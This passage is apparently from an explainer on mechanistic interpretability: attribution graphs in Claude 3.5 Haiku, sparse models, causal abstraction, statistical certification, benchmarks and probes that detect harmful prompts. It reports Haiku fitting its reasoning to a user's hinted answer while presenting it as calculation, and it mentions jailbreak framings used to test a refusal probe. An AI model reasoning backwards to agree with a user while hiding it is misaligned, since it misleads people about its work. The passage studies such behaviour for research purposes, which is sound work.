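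In other respects the tests are lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually change several features at once, try a range of layers and keep the layer with the largest effect. They mostly check whether an effect goes in the right direction and don't predict its size. Their technique also clamps activations in the layers where they make the change, so some of the agreement with the graph is automatic. For this reason Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

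The team also compared the graphs with interventions more systematically. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. They then made matching changes in the original model and its corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew quickly over further layers. Claims about nearby steps are therefore safer than claims about the long chain of steps from a prompt to an answer.

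### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have produced this answer by working out that the state is Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using an association between Dallas and Austin memorised from similar sentences in its training data.

The attribution graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". "Dallas" features also linked directly to "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for saying the name of a capital, and the model then named other state capitals. When the features for saying a capital were suppressed, the model continued with something other than a capital.

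A further experiment gives the best evidence for the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is much more convincing than making the model fail, because almost any sufficiently large disturbance can spoil an answer, but an arbitrary one would be very unlikely to produce the capital of the state that the experimenters had inserted. In the terms of Mueller and colleagues, the representation of the state is a mediator between the prompt and the answer. The experiment doesn't show how much the original answer depended on that representation, because the direct route from Dallas to Austin was active too. Swaps that inserted a place other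 than a US state also needed a stronger intervention.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds two-digit numbers in a less familiar way. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", one route estimated the sum, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to one for a sum near 92. A separate route handled the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to a feature for that pair, which promoted answers ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

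The features for particular pairs of digits act like entries in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs them. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Writing h(x, y) for its input on the problem x + y,

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

because each side contains the same four contributions. If a feature is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right is positive too. A feature that reads the two numbers directly therefore can't respond to every pair that makes 5 without also responding to some pair that doesn't. The network has to recognise particular pairs first and combine them into sums later.

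Interventions largely confirmed that the two routes are separate. Suppressing the features for the final 6 left the estimate of size mostly intact, but the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact number, because suppressing the final 9 gave 91, while the same logic would give 92.

The pair feature was also active outside arithmetic problems, such as in a table of astronomical measurements, where the next time could be worked out by addition, and in academic citations, where a journal's volume number and founding year determine the year of publication. In one citation, the model was about to write 1995, but replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 changed this to 1998. The same feature had therefore caused an answer in a setting that a test of addition would probably not include.

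When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this version of the question contained the same kinds of features as before, with an approximate sum instead of a step that carried the 1. The reply was partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit. But it described a procedure that people write about, and learning to imitate such descriptions is a different process from learning to add.

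### A hint and an unexpected plan

Another case is closer to the expert sentence. Haiku had to find the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its chain of thought, Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the attribution graph, it got this number by working backwards, dividing the user's answer by the 5 it was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the response away from 0.8.

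Changing the suggested answer also changed the answer the chain of thought reached, so a prompt experiment alone could have shown that the hint mattered. The graph also showed how the hint led to the answer, which was hidden in the written reasoning because it looked like a calculation. It didn't show why the model used the hint, and the researchers admit that they had a clear idea of what they would find.

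Graphs can also reveal causes that researchers did not expect. When Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. Changing those features at the line break altered the final word, while the same change at other positions had no effect. The researchers found such plans in about half of the poems they investigated.

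### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. They built the method and also judged which results were satisfying. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. An experienced user can usually get the overall picture from a graph within one or two hours, but testing it takes longer.

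Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Haiku because its weights are private, but Anthropic has since released its tools and applied them to two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability results.

Holding the attention patterns fixed is the most serious limitation for a question like the expert case. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that respond to text following "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model does this by directing attention to the right option. Working manually, the researchers then found three features that fire on correct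 answers and have a causal effect, but their account of how these features steer attention is partly conjecture.

The expert case is also a multiple-choice question. A graph could show information moving from the expert sentence to the position where the model answers. But if the sentence worked by shifting attention from the right option to X, the graph would leave out the step we wanted to explain, because it treats the new attention pattern as given.

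**Missing features.** Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so a trace that reaches one stops there. They can make up most of the nodes when the prompt is unusual. In one test, a user asked for password-stealing software in a jumble of capital and small letters, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the jumbled words were error terms, so researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. This is a problem for safety work, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

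A feature can also contribute to an answer by being inactive. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, but a familiar name suppresses them. If the model makes up an answer about a person barely mentioned in its training data, part of the reason may be that these features were inactive. Attribution graphs contain only active features, so researchers have to guess which inactive ones matter and add them. They found the features in this example by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

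The researchers can also mislabel features. Even for addition, where they could check a feature against all 10,000 problems, they at first thought the feature for 6 + 9 responded to any sum ending in 5. They expect worse mistakes with vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal.

The transcoder can also misrepresent the steps. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. The merged graph is much easier to read, but it can't show that "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features appeared to reinforce each other along the chain. If the original model works like that, the merged graph gets its causal structure wrong.

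Each graph covers one output on one prompt, so it reveals little about a model's general tendencies. Ameisen and colleagues tried to calculate connections that hold on every prompt, but many of the strongest they found have no effect in practice because they link features that are never active together. The results were clear mainly in narrow areas such as addition. Graphs are also hard to match with one another because features are often too specific. When the team collected twelve prompts that Haiku continues with "during", no feature was active on all of them. Whether the circuit changes from prompt to prompt is a separate question.

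### Training a model to be readable

Most of these difficulties arise because researchers have to translate a tangled network into something simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out that circuits found through a replacement may reflect how researchers chose to simplify the model as well as what the model does. To avoid the translation, their team at OpenAI trained small transformers that are simpler from the start.

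In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so nearly everything connects to everything else. Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections has little capacity to mix unrelated concepts, and a person can follow the connections that remain.

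They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they used an algorithm to search for the smallest circuit that could still do the task to a set standard when every other part of the network was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting text.

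One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task had 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP contained one neuron that detected quotation marks and another that distinguished single from double. A later attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. Unlike an attribution graph, this account shows why the model attends to the opening mark.

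The tests of these circuits are also stricter than ordinary patching. The circuit still did the task when the researchers froze the rest of the network, and performance collapsed when they removed the circuit and left everything else running. This is good evidence that the circuit is necessary and sufficient for the task, although the tests measured average performance over many examples and not one particular answer.

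A second circuit led to a testable prediction. One model determines how many brackets are needed to close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. If that is how it works, a longer list should dilute the signal and cause the model to write too few closing brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. The team interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

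The method would help explain existing models if a sparse model could stand in for one. Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that convert the activations of each into those of the other. They describe their results as preliminary. Even if the approach succeeds, it will raise the same question as transcoders: whether the readable model and the original produce the same outputs through the same mechanism.

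### Whether the neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks much of this translation may be unnecessary. He co-wrote the early work on circuits and later started OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), he argues that researchers misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts.

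His best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. For years researchers cited it as a case of arbitrary mixing. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. He calls this pattern recursive generalisation. A neuron first responds to one feature and comes to respond to related ones during training, until the latest look unrelated to the first. For example, one language neuron came to respond to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

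Cammarata supports this with a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model. He separately counted the positive and negative sides of a neuron's range, which he calls its poles. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that his 2023 project could interpret only 1.7% of those neurons, but that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500.

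If Cammarata is right, the ambitious view becomes much stronger. Ameisen and colleagues note that researchers can build attribution graphs from a model's own neurons. Such a graph would describe the model's MLPs directly, without a transcoder that might work differently. In their comparison, however, neurons did worse than transcoder features on every measure, so Cammarata would also have to overturn that result.

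An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. He argues that Cammarata's standard for a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still look to him like mixtures. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the essay an important advance, but points out that the apparent jump from 1.7% to 90% compares figures from different models.

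The comparison within GPT-2 XL avoids that problem. A sample of 500 puts the 70% within about four percentage points of the figure for the whole model, so sampling error can't explain the rise from 1.7%. But the tools improved between the two studies and the criterion for success may also have changed, so the figures don't show how much of the rise is due to each. In a good test, independent judges would use a neuron's description to predict its activation on new text, including text where it is only weakly active. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the technical paper meant to accompany it has not yet appeared.

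Nanda's other objection would stand even if the audit is right. Neurons work in combination, so we may understand part of what each one does and still not have the complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with an apparently harmless neuron for socks. In the expert case, a researcher who found a neuron that reliably responds to mentions of expertise would still have to trace its effects through later layers and attention before calling it the reason the model answered X.

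## The view that a causal claim is only as good as its stated assumptions

When researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of Texas with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Few people doubt that an experiment like this is evidence about causes. But some researchers, who apply ideas from causal inference (the study of when data justify a causal claim) to interpretability, think the experiment isn't enough by itself. It shows that changing something changed the output, but identifying what that something was requires assumptions, and these researchers want them written down.

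### Stating the question precisely

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to begin by naming the estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. In the expert case, the estimand might be the average fall in the probability of X, over all questions of a certain kind, when a neutral sentence replaces the expert sentence. A test on 200 questions only estimates this average. A classifier's accuracy in reading the expert's choice from layer 12 is a different estimand, and a high value for one doesn't imply a high value for the other, as Eftekharizadeh's study illustrated.

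A causal claim also needs an intervention class, which is the set of changes it covers. Setting an attention head to zero, setting it to its average and copying its value from another run are different interventions and can give different results. Another common choice is steering, which adds a multiple of some direction v to an activation h:

new h = h + αv

If the model refuses more requests as α grows, the researcher has found a way to control refusal. Joshi and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that the model itself uses the direction v to decide whether to refuse. The direction may mix several concepts, or it may work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.

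Explanations that predict the same result for every intervention in the class belong to the same equivalence class. An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every explanation in that equivalence class and a different value for other equivalence classes. We can then measure the estimand to find which equivalence class contains the correct explanation, but not which explanation within it is correct.

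In the expert case, the model may be deferring to authority or just responding to the mention of an option. Both explanations can predict that a patch will restore the right answer, so running the same patch on 10,000 more prompts would not help to choose between them, but varying who names the option might. Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

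How much a researcher needs to identify depends on the task. For sorting requests into two groups, Joshi and colleagues require only that the recovered features keep the groups separable, so the features can be mixtures of the underlying concepts. Editing one piece of a model's knowledge requires more, because the researcher has to pick out the individual element to change.

### Swapping an intermediate value

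Causal abstraction is the most developed method for testing a hypothesis about the steps of a computation. Researchers change matching parts of a simple algorithm and a network, then check whether the two respond alike. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that takes three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. Correct sums don't reveal the procedure, since the network could add the numbers in any order or all at once. The hypothesis is that the network first computes P = a + b and then adds c.

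1. The researcher writes the hypothesis as an algorithm: P = a + b, output = P + c.
2. The researcher proposes a location in the network that might hold P, such as certain activations at a certain layer.
3. The network processes a source input, (1, 1, 5), and the researcher records the activation at that location.
4. The network processes a base input, (2, 3, 4), for which it would normally output 9. This time the researcher inserts the recorded activation.
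5. The researcher makes the same change in the algorithm. P was 1 + 1 = 2 on the source input, so the algorithm now outputs 2 + 4 = 6.
6. If the network also outputs 6, it has passed this test.

Geiger and colleagues call the swap an interchange intervention. It is a form of activation patching in which the hypothesis predicts the exact output before the swap is made, and most rival hypotheses predict a different one.

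| What the location holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| a only | 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 |
| b only | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| c only | 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 |
| b + c | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| a + c | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| a + b + c | 7 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

An output of 6 rules out every other row. An output of 8 would refute the hypothesis, but the researcher would need another pair of inputs to find out whether the location holds a or b + c.

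If the network matches the algorithm for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for the location of c, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. A probe might still read c from the location thought to hold P, but the swaps would show that the network doesn't take c from there.

Even a perfect result doesn't rule out the possibility that the location holds a and b separately and the network adds all three numbers later. The swap would then bring in 1 and 1, and the output would still be 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The outputs would also match for every other pair of inputs. The algorithm still counts as an abstraction of this network, because the location affects the output only through the total of a and b. But it would be wrong to say that the network has already added them at that point. To support that claim, a researcher needs a different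 intervention, such as trying to swap a without b within the same location.

### Scoring the swaps and searching for P

Real networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report the proportion that succeed, known as interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps on which network and algorithm give the same output / all swaps

If 170 out of 200 swaps match, the accuracy is 85%, compared with about 6.7% for a location that has no influence on the output. With numbers from 1 to 10 chosen at random, a + b is the same in the base and source inputs about 6.7% of the time, and in those cases the algorithm predicts no change.

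The baseline is much higher when there are only two possible outputs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper on training networks to follow a given algorithm, describes a tiny network that answers "true" exactly when both of its inputs are true. The network was right on all four possible inputs but disagreed with the hypothesised algorithm on 6 of 32 swaps, an accuracy of 81.25%. Its correct answers therefore didn't establish that it followed the algorithm. If the algorithm's two variables simply copy the inputs, 81.25% is also not far above the baseline, because locations with no effect on the output would score 75%.

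Researchers also have to find the location. P may not correspond to any particular neurons, so a method called distributed alignment search looks for directions. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of directions, k. A matrix R, with one row for each direction, reads k coordinates from an activation, and its transpose Rᵀ converts coordinates back into an activation. The swap replaces only those coordinates:

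new h = h(base) + Rᵀ(R h(source) − R h(base))

Suppose there are two neurons and one direction, (0.6, 0.8). The base activation is (3, 4), so its coordinate along the direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, matching P = 2 + 3. The source activation is (2, 1), with a coordinate of 2. The edit subtracts 3 along the direction and gives (1.2, 1.6), whose coordinate is 2, the same as the source's. The edit doesn't change anything at right angles to the direction, and neither neuron takes its value from the source run.

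The search starts with an arbitrary R and keeps the network's weights fixed. It adjusts R so that as many training swaps as possible give the output that the algorithm predicts. The researcher can then check the result on new pairs of inputs. Because the search optimises for success, a good score may only reflect how well the search can fit R to the training swaps. A control like Eftekharizadeh's scrambled labels would help to show how much of the score the search can produce without a real correspondence between the network and the algorithm.

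Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, carried out the addition test on GPT-2 small, an early language model that they had trained further until it added three numbers perfectly. They could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the complete sum by layer 11. Between those layers, the hypothesis that the model had added the first two numbers was only partly accurate. It still did better than either of the other pairings, probably because the model has access to the first number when it processes the second, but not yet to the third.

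The hypothesis that the model had already added all three numbers got a perfect score at every layer, even early layers where the numbers were still separate. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model because it includes no intermediate steps. Testing it means copying everything relevant from the source run, which is bound to produce the source run's answer. A high score is therefore weak evidence for a hypothesis unless the hypothesis could easily have failed the test.

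They also ask what a score of 70% means, since the algorithm might describe the network well on most inputs or might be completely misleading. They let different algorithms explain different inputs, then report how many inputs a nontrivial algorithm covers. On a logic task, single algorithms explained at most about 50% of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while one combination explained 75%. This approach is closer to what someone asking about a particular answer needs, because they can check whether the explanation covers that input. However, the inputs were assigned to algorithms after seeing which swaps succeeded, so the result doesn't yet let us predict which algorithm the model will use on a new input.

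Geiger and colleagues also applied the method beyond toy sums, to two networks that judged how pairs of logically complex sentences were related. The more accurate network, based on the language model BERT, got 88% of the test questions right and partly followed the steps of the logical theory behind the questions. The other got 46% right and showed no such structure. More recently, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used the same score and a similar search to study addition in Llama.

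### What published papers leave unstated

Economists who claim a causal effect normally explain near the start of a paper what justifies the claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. They argue that researchers often report a good test result as if it established the cause, when it does so only under assumptions that the test doesn't check. They sum up the complaint as "Validation is not identification" and give an example for each of four common methods.

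| Method | Usual evidence | Assumption left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patch changes the output | The patch acts through the route the model normally uses, and the researcher has found all the routes |
| Sparse autoencoders | Strengthening a feature changes behaviour | The features are the model's own basic units and not one of many possible ways to divide up its activations |
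| Causal abstraction | High accuracy on swaps | The search found a real correspondence and not an artefact of optimisation |
| Probing with ablation | Removing a direction or neuron changes behaviour | The concept sits in a small part of the activations, and the ablation removed all of it |

Lin and Liu first audited ten papers chosen to represent these methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six partly discussed them. None tested whether its causal claim could be false, though three did a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a good test result as support for a causal claim, and three more did so with caveats. The other two separated the test result from the causal claim, and both were about ways in which the usual tests fail.

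In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section on assumptions. They counted 19 papers that substituted a test result for an argument about identification, or 26 under a more permissive rule. But the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year and venue. An abstract can't show whether the body of a paper contains a section on assumptions, so finding none in 30 papers is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The coders also agreed on only 57% of the papers when rating how fully assumptions were disclosed. Lin and Liu acknowledge that neither audit measures how common the problem is in the field.

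Joshi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. Roughly half were worded in a way that could suggest a stronger kind of causal claim than the evidence supported. For instance, a paper might report a successful patch and then say that the model "encodes" a concept at that location. Such verbs are often conventional shorthand, so these are only possible overstatements.

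The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts, because a reader can't judge whether a conclusion follows without knowing what it rests on. Lin and Liu ask for five things:

1. The abstract should make clear whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, it should name the strategy that is supposed to identify it.
3. A numbered section should list the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
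4. For each core assumption, the paper should offer a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption fails, or a finding that would count against it.
5. The discussion should explain how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions were false.

Suppose a paper reported that one attention head makes a model follow experts, on the evidence that patching that head restored the right answer. The paper would have to state its assumptions that no other head carries the cue, that the patch doesn't switch on a route that is normally idle, and that the gap in logits is a good measure of deference. A reader could then test the first assumption by ablating only that head. If the model still follows the expert, the assumption is false, and the paper should claim only that the head contributes.

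Lin and Liu concede that authors might fill such sections with boilerplate. Their protocol would at least give reviewers something specific to object to, but it can't ensure that authors think of the assumption that turns out to matter.

### How certain the number is

Even a well-chosen intervention gives an uncertain result if researchers run it only a few times. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a way to put confidence intervals on such results. The researcher states which inputs and which interventions the claim is about, samples from both, and scores each test between 0 and 1. The estimand is the average score over all such tests. If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, the average lies within this distance of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ:

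√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. An accuracy of 85% over 200 swaps then has a margin of 9.6 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 75% to 95%. Reducing the margin to one point would take more than 18,000 swaps.

Researchers often check the results as they arrive and stop when the evidence looks strong enough. The formula doesn't allow for this, because someone who keeps checking has many chances to stop when the evidence looks strong by luck. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which give a new interval after every test, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value.

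The simplest version gives wide intervals. A better one uses the idea of a gambler who bets against each possible value of the average. If a value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so the researcher can exclude any value for which the gambler does so. The intervals from this version narrow quickly when the scores vary little, and in Asiaee's experiments it typically took a tenth to a thirtieth as many tests to reach the same conclusion.

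The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures. They then weight each result to correct for the uneven sampling, so the average still applies to the original population. Anyone who scans many components and reports the best one needs a further correction, because about five of 100 separate 95% intervals could miss the true value by chance.

One of Asiaee's experiments shows why a claim that a compressed network is faithful to the original should state which interventions were used to test it. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, he compressed one layer from 512 units to 256 and tested whether the network still behaved like the original. Each test swapped some of the remaining units between two images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best compressed version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time, and 64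 tests were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. When the chance was 50%, the same version agreed only 68.9% of the time.

More precise estimates don't settle what the cause is, either. Asiaee also tested circuits in GPT-2 small for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Restoring three attention heads recovered 96.4% of the normal behaviour, and restoring thirteen recovered 97.2%, with margins of about half a percentage point. Both estimates are precise, but we can't determine from them which set of heads should count as the circuit. Asiaee says that his method addresses estimation and not identification.

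### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Researchers have usually tested new methods on tasks and measures they chose themselves, which makes it hard to tell whether one method improves on another. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). It has four kinds of task: completing sentences like the one about Mary, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and answering school science questions. Each input comes with fixed alternative inputs for patching, so every method is tested with the same interventions. Part of the test set is private, to stop researchers from tuning their methods to it.

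One track of the benchmark measures how well a method finds circuits. It replaces the activations outside a proposed circuit C with values from an alternative input and checks how much of the model's normal behaviour survives:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference in logits between two answers, N is the full network and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component is replaced. If m is 5 for the full network, −1 for the empty circuit and 3.8 for the proposed circuit, the proposed circuit's faithfulness is 4.8 / 6, or 80%.

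A large enough circuit will always do well, so the benchmark calculates faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and combines the results into two scores. One rewards circuits that perform the task well, and the other measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the model's. A circuit that leaves out components that hurt performance can have a faithfulness of 130%, which improves the first score but counts as an error of 30 points in the second. Someone investigating why a model followed a mistaken expert would want the second score, because the components that pushed the model towards the wrong answer are part of the explanation.

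In the other track, researchers are given an algorithm and try to find one of its variables in the network. The swaps work like those in the addition example. Distributed alignment search did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. Alignment search had some advantage, because it learns from the variable it has to find, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features without information about the task. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a readable feature corresponds to a variable in the model's computation.

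The benchmark has already led to improvements. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes an open competition on both tracks, in which researchers found better circuits by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects. They also got substantially better at finding variables by letting the map from activations to variables be nonlinear. This flexibility is risky because a map with no restrictions can make any network appear to follow any algorithm.

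Nobody knows the true circuit in most of the benchmark's models, so methods' answers can't be checked against it. One model was trained to contain a known circuit for the task about names, which made it possible to count how many connections each method got right. For the other models, a high score means that a method succeeded on the interventions and variables that the benchmark specifies.

### Who chooses the variables

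All of these methods require someone to choose the variables before testing begins. A common objection is that this choice is subjective and that the mathematics that follows makes it look more objective than it is. In 2016, the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán raised a similar problem with asking whether obesity causes death. The question has no definite answer until we say how a person's weight would change, because surgery, exercise and illness could have very different effects.

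"Deference to experts" has the same problem. It might mean trusting anyone described as an expert, giving way to any confident statement, or changing an answer only when unsure of it. Each meaning calls for different prompts and interventions, and we can't use statistics to decide which one we should care about. According to Mueller and colleagues' survey of interpretability methods, the choice of unit is just as unsettled. Researchers can study whole layers, single neurons, groups of neurons or directions, and they often don't define which units their explanations are about.

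Even the choice of comparison input changes what an experiment tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues note that comparing the sentence about Mary and John with one containing a random name changes the task to preferring "Mary" to a random name. This is easier than working out which of the two people received the drink, and the model may use a different mechanism for it.

Some researchers think there is still a right answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the internal structure of a network that has learned to generalise already contains an explanation of its behaviour. They distinguish explanations that only produce the same outputs as the network from those whose intermediate steps also match the network's. They think that what the second kind has to match doesn't depend on the researcher's interests.

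This standard is useful for rejecting explanations that only get the outputs right. It doesn't remove the choice, though, because any description short enough to follow leaves things out, and what we can safely leave out depends on what we want to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise.

A better reply to the objection is that people do choose the variables, but this doesn't make the results arbitrary. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) say that an algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network relative to a particular alignment, meaning a stated match between the algorithm's variables and places in the network. We choose to test whether a network stores a + b in a particular place, but our hopes don't affect whether it then outputs 6 or something else.

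In the expert case, a researcher could define deference as the rise in the probability of X when "expert" replaces "student" in an otherwise identical sentence. A critic might say that this measures a response to one word, not deference. The critic could then propose other sentences, have people judge independently whether they express expert authority, and rerun the experiment with them. If the effect persists, calling it deference is more reasonable. If it appears only with the word "expert", the first result is still valid, but only as a finding about that word.

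## The view that internal evidence should be judged by its usefulness

On the pragmatic view, we should judge interpretability tools by whether they do a measurable job better than simpler methods. For example, a hospital might want a warning whenever a model is about to repeat a senior doctor's mistake. It needs the warnings to come at the right times, and may not care whether researchers agree to call the effect deference. On a more sceptical view, large networks may also have no explanation short enough for a person to understand.

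Google DeepMind's interpretability team is the best-known supporter of the pragmatic view, although it used to aim for a complete account of how networks work. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the team's leader, Neel Nanda, said that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead".

### Testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few readable features. It measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed the activations with few features active. But nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare with, so a better reconstruction didn't show that the team had found the concepts the model uses. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the team's results on a practical task instead,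 detecting whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful.

A plain linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. The researchers thought a probe restricted to a few readable features would have less opportunity to do this, so they predicted it would do better on unfamiliar prompts.

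They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of a version of Google's open model Gemma 2. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, such as an instruction to play a character in a television show. Other prompts contained alarming text but asked for something harmless, such as the number of words in it. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Its jailbreaks, and its ways of making harmless requests look harmful, did not appear in the training prompts.

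The score was the probability that a probe ranked a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

| Type of probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit the training data | Below the plain probe |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Near perfect | Distinctly worse than the plain probe |
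| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | About 0.002 below the plain probe | About 0.048 below the plain probe |

The last row shows that the autoencoder discarded some information relevant to harmful intent. The loss was barely noticeable on familiar prompts but more than 25 times as large on unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had expected autoencoders to have an advantage. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between the feature-based probes and the plain probe.

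The autoencoders did help the researchers find faults in their data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison. This helped the plain probe too, so the results slightly understate what the autoencoders contributed.

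In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes that use sparse autoencoders with plain probes in four kinds of difficult setting. Plain probes did better on average in each, and simple methods could find dataset faults similar to those found with autoencoders. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising early results for autoencoders disappeared once the researchers worked hard to find a strong alternative. These results are not fully independent of DeepMind's, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects.

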